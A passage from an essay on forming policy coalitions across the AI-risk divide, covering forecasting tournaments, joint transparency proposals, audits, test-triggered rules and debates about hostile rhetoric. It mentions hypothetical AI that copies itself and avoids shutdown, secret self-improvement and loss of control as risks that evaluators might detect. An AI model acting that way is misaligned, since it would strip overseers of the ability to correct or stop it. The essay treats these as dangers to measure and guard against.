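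Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held a video call every fortnight with one member of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in the few times a discussion turned combative.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
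|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
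| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change at the top of the table had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. They expected very capable AI at about the same time, but disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned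 group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many other species.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift beliefs about the long-term risk. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A coalition may therefore never form if its members must first agree about extinction.

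A coalition may not need its members to agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. One sceptic in a project on AI risk thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Other sceptics in the project also described their own low estimates as worrying. But these sceptics had agreed to spend weeks on the subject, and people can doubt that AI will cause extinction without wanting it built quickly with few rules. How an accelerationist investor would behave in such a project is unknown.

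A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that if an argument fails to persuade clever people chosen for their forecasting record, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. That is a serious point, but superforecasters had already badly underestimated AI's progress. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, shows that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in 2025. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy didn't predict forecasters' views on long-term risk, so neither side's record settles the dispute.

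Agreement on smaller dangers looks easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. These questions differ from the one about extinction, so the survey doesn't show that the earlier gap has closed. But it does suggest that a bill about infrastructure and cyberattacks could attract people who reject the case for a pause.

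### Texts that opponents sign together

Opponents can also write down what they already agree on. Readers then hear about a proposal from someone who usually disagrees with its supporters. Bristow and colleagues call such people "surprising validators" and think they help groups understand each other.

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to promise not to criticise the company, published a joint proposal with the policy analyst Dean Ball. They still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed weeks earlier. But as they explain in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they found in private conversation that both were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading and thought the public knew too little to decide.

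The second text, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, came a year later. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written "AI as Normal Technology", in which they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread gradually. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied.

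| Subject | Kokotajlo and Ball (2024) | The two teams (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities | Labs tell the public when a model first reaches a major new ability, anonymously if need be | Information on the latest abilities flows quickly to the public |
| Intended behaviour | Labs publish the goals and principles they train models to follow | The same information reaches the public |
| Safety reasoning | Labs publish their case that a model is safe, with redactions and no need for official approval | Labs publish detailed safety reports, and independent auditors test models during and after training |
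| Whistleblowers | Protections modelled on SB 1047 | Stronger protections, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers |
| Government | A federal institute could pass on the disclosures | Officials gain the expertise to track AI and look out for secret, rapid self-improvement |
| Control | Not covered | No AI in charge of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and safeguards that work even if alignment fails |
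| Research and use | Not covered | More alignment research, and wider use of AI across the economy |

The teams still disagreed about what happens once AI matches top humans at nearly everything. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought safeguards other than alignment would fail against systems much more capable than people, and their median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's side had called the disagreement "paradigmatic" in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* discusses why the two views have no easy middle ground.

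California's SB 53 later covered both transparency and whistleblowers, as Kokotajlo and Ball had wanted. Ball went on to work at the White House, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* counted both men in a growing coalition for transparency. But other people wanted the same things, so this doesn't show that their joint text changed anyone's vote.

The teams also promised to develop measurements that would help show which of the futures they describe is arriving. Kapoor and Narayanan have since led a project called CRUX, which tests AI on long, realistic tasks instead of standard benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) make the case for this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In a second CRUX study, the researchers recorded their own predictions before the tests began, according to MINT's *CRUX's shadow evaluations test self-improvement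 claims from Anthropic and Weco* (2026), which is good practice when people may later disagree about what a result means. But nobody from the "AI 2027" team is among the 18 people who wrote the first CRUX paper, so CRUX doesn't seem to be the joint measurement the teams promised.

Both texts leave out the terms that have defeated bills in Congress. Neither takes a position on overriding state laws or gives a regulator the power to block a release. Kokotajlo and Ball expressly ruled out official approval of safety cases. Joint texts are easiest to write about measures that require small concessions from each side, but a coalition has to survive the ones that require large concessions. The writers also spoke only for themselves, so their promises didn't bind any company or party.

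### Terms that need little trust

A coalition can also write its agreement so that members depend less on each other's honesty. Suppose that, in the trust game, a company gets 4 units from cheating a partner and 3 from cooperating. If an inspector catches half of all cheats and the penalty is 3 units, cheating yields only 2.5 on average, so even a dishonest company does better by keeping its word. If the inspector catches only one cheat in five, cheating yields 3.4 and the company does better by cheating.

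The usefulness of an outside audit depends on the auditor's chance of finding problems. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, where appropriate before and during training, and to be open about how they did it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines what that should mean in practice. One suggestion is that companies disclose which outside bodies they have hired to test a model, with what resources and for how many weeks. A critic who distrusts the lab could then judge whether the testers had enough time and resources.

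Auditors also need freedom to report what they find. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had spent months on a project to warn the public that labs could lose control of AI, objects that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. Audits on those terms mainly reassure people who already trust the lab. Audits are also unlikely to reassure a side that sees the auditor as an ally of the other, and Sacks already doubts METR's independence. A coalition could let each side nominate an auditor and publish both reports, though two audits would cost more and might contradict each other.

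Compulsory disclosure is less demanding for companies than an audit. Anthropic's draft rules would make large developers publish their safety frameworks, name an executive responsible for them and keep old versions for at least five years. Critics could then compare what a company promised with what it did. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* acknowledges that views differ on whether AI could be catastrophic and argues that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether further rules are needed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) similarly argues that reporting to government, industry and civil society would lead to better-targeted regulation. People who doubt that AI could be catastrophic can support disclosure because they expect the reports to show nothing alarming. But a company can also support disclosure to postpone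 stronger rules, so safety advocates should ask for a date by which Congress will act on what it learns.

Disclosing who funds advocacy is even easier. A public register covering safety groups, accelerationist groups and company-funded campaigns would make suspicions like OpenAI's about Musk and Encode simple to check. It would not end arguments about money, because Parker Thayer built his theory about Coxon from ties that journalists could already trace. Donors who fear harassment would have a reason to stay out, and a voluntary register would attract the groups with the least to hide.

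Disagreement over forecasts can make it easier to agree on rules that take effect only after a specified test result. Suppose a licensing rule would leave accelerationists 20 units worse off and safety advocates 20 units better off. Accelerationists would refuse it if it applied at once. Now suppose it applied only after an agreed tester found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Accelerationists who think this is 5% likely would expect to lose 1 unit, and advocates who think it is 60% likely would expect to gain 12. If the advocates gave accelerationists something worth 2 units in return, both sides would expect to come out ahead. The deal would be harder to reach if both sides had the same forecast.

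Such a rule also tests sincerity a little. Someone who calls the danger science fiction but opposes a rule that only the danger could trigger has to give another reason. It may be a good one, such as the fear that officials will lower the bar later. The parties would need to agree in advance on the test and who would run it, and findings by Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that even this would be difficult. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power. A safety advocate may also fear that the first clear proof will come too late to act on, which would make a trigger worth much less to her than this calculation allows.

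Relations with China require the most caution. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a 2026 proposal, starts from a "trustless" agreement between the US and China, in which neither would rely on the other's word. It therefore discusses who should have enough live access to data centres to be confident about what is running there. However, inspectors who can see enough to verify an agreement may also see secrets worth stealing.

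Single-issue coalitions avoid the problem of motives because members need only agree on the measure. They are worth trying in the quarrel between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction. Bristow and colleagues find that the first group cares most about those who bear the heaviest burdens, and the second about the greatest number of people, including future generations. But both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both fear that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove. A single law on independent audits could require tests for both discrimination and loss of control without either group having to adopt the other's philosophy.

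Such an alliance would probably break over money and attention. Critics of present harms already complain that talk of extinction "hijacks" the debate and drains funding from their work, and they will complain again if the auditors can afford only one set of tests. The agreement should therefore fix the budget for each kind of test. It should also bring both kinds into force on the same day, because a partner that gets everything it wants in the first year has little reason to stay.

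### Conciliation and its critics

All these methods require opponents to sit down together, and some people in the AI dispute think the way safety advocates talk makes this less likely. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Andrew Critch (2026) warns against "promoting enmity", or drawing attention to hostility between groups in ways that make it more likely. His example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

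Critch distinguishes enmity from conflict. People in conflict may still look for a solution that suits both sides, but enemies generally don't. If Alice decides that Bob wants the opposite of everything she wants, she will stop looking for a deal. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other are also more likely to try. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but even a speaker who sincerely believes that two leaders hate each other chooses how often, how loudly and to whom to say so. A remark to one colleague does much less harm than a post that millions may read.

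The reasoning matches the trust game, where a lower estimate of the other side's honesty can lead a player to refuse a deal they would otherwise accept. Critch offers less evidence that safety advocates are lowering those estimates. He thinks perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity to some degree, but he relies mainly on private conversations that he prefers not to make public.

The most important objection from commenters on his post is that enmity is often one-sided. If AI companies already treat regulators as enemies, and regulators think they are dealing with partners, warning the regulators helps them. In the trust game too, a side that faces a cheat should hold out, and persuading it to be more trusting harms it. One commenter added that open hostility can give a party that has been attacking with impunity a reason to negotiate.

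Another objection is that politeness distorts the truth. One commenter cited Amodei and Altman, whose relationship he thinks is much worse than ordinary rivalry. Diplomats and researchers who plan for the two to cooperate will plan badly if everyone is too tactful to mention this.

Conciliation can also make a warning harder to believe. Someone who thinks a company may kill everyone but speaks of it as a valued partner sounds insincere. Safety advocates who soften their language for the sake of a coalition may therefore strengthen the suspicion that their fears are a sales pitch.

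Movements also need attention, and confrontation attracts it. Coxon's resignation reached a very large audience and briefly gave a Senate bill momentum. Campaigns against data centres won nearly all their local votes in November without the industry's consent. When campaigners can outvote an opponent, they have little need for its goodwill. But a federal AI law needs votes from both parties, and campaigners will later have to ask some of the people they insult for help.

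Coxon's example suggests a way to keep most of the benefit of confrontation. Because he accused the labs of recklessness and not of lying, Hubinger could publicly agree with him and stay at Anthropic. Several commenters made a similar distinction. One wrote that pointing to a group's negligence can rouse people without calling the group malicious. Another feared that lab researchers who are called evil, rather than told that their work is dangerous, will stop listening or decide they have nothing left to lose. A third said that such language drives away AI researchers who might have changed their minds. Nobody has tested whether lab staff respond in these ways, but a study could show them two versions of the same criticism.

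Some accusations of dishonesty are true, and this distinction should not protect people who lie. If documents show that a lab hid a failed safety test, its critics should say so plainly, and a coalition that punished them for it would be useless as a check on its own members.

Zack Davis takes a more radical position in his 2023 LessWrong post "Assume Bad Faith". He argues that hidden motives are so common that nobody should be shocked to find them, and that people can usually keep discussing the arguments on their merits. Someone who follows this advice can deal with opponents without being naive about them or first settling whether they are sincere. This works well for public arguments, such as whether American rules would help China, but fails for claims that only one side can check, such as a lab's claim that its unreleased model is safe. Those claims require either trust or an auditor.

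Conciliation is most dangerous when an insincere opponent uses the talks to cause delay. A company that wants no law can attend every meeting, praise the spirit of cooperation and keep asking for more rounds of comments until the session of Congress ends. Its opponents can safely be courteous, but they may lose a lot if they postpone their other plans. Safety advocates can protect themselves by setting a deadline and continuing to work for state laws while they negotiate. Accelerationists have the same problem, since a Democratic majority that takes office in January can also keep talking until it needs them less.
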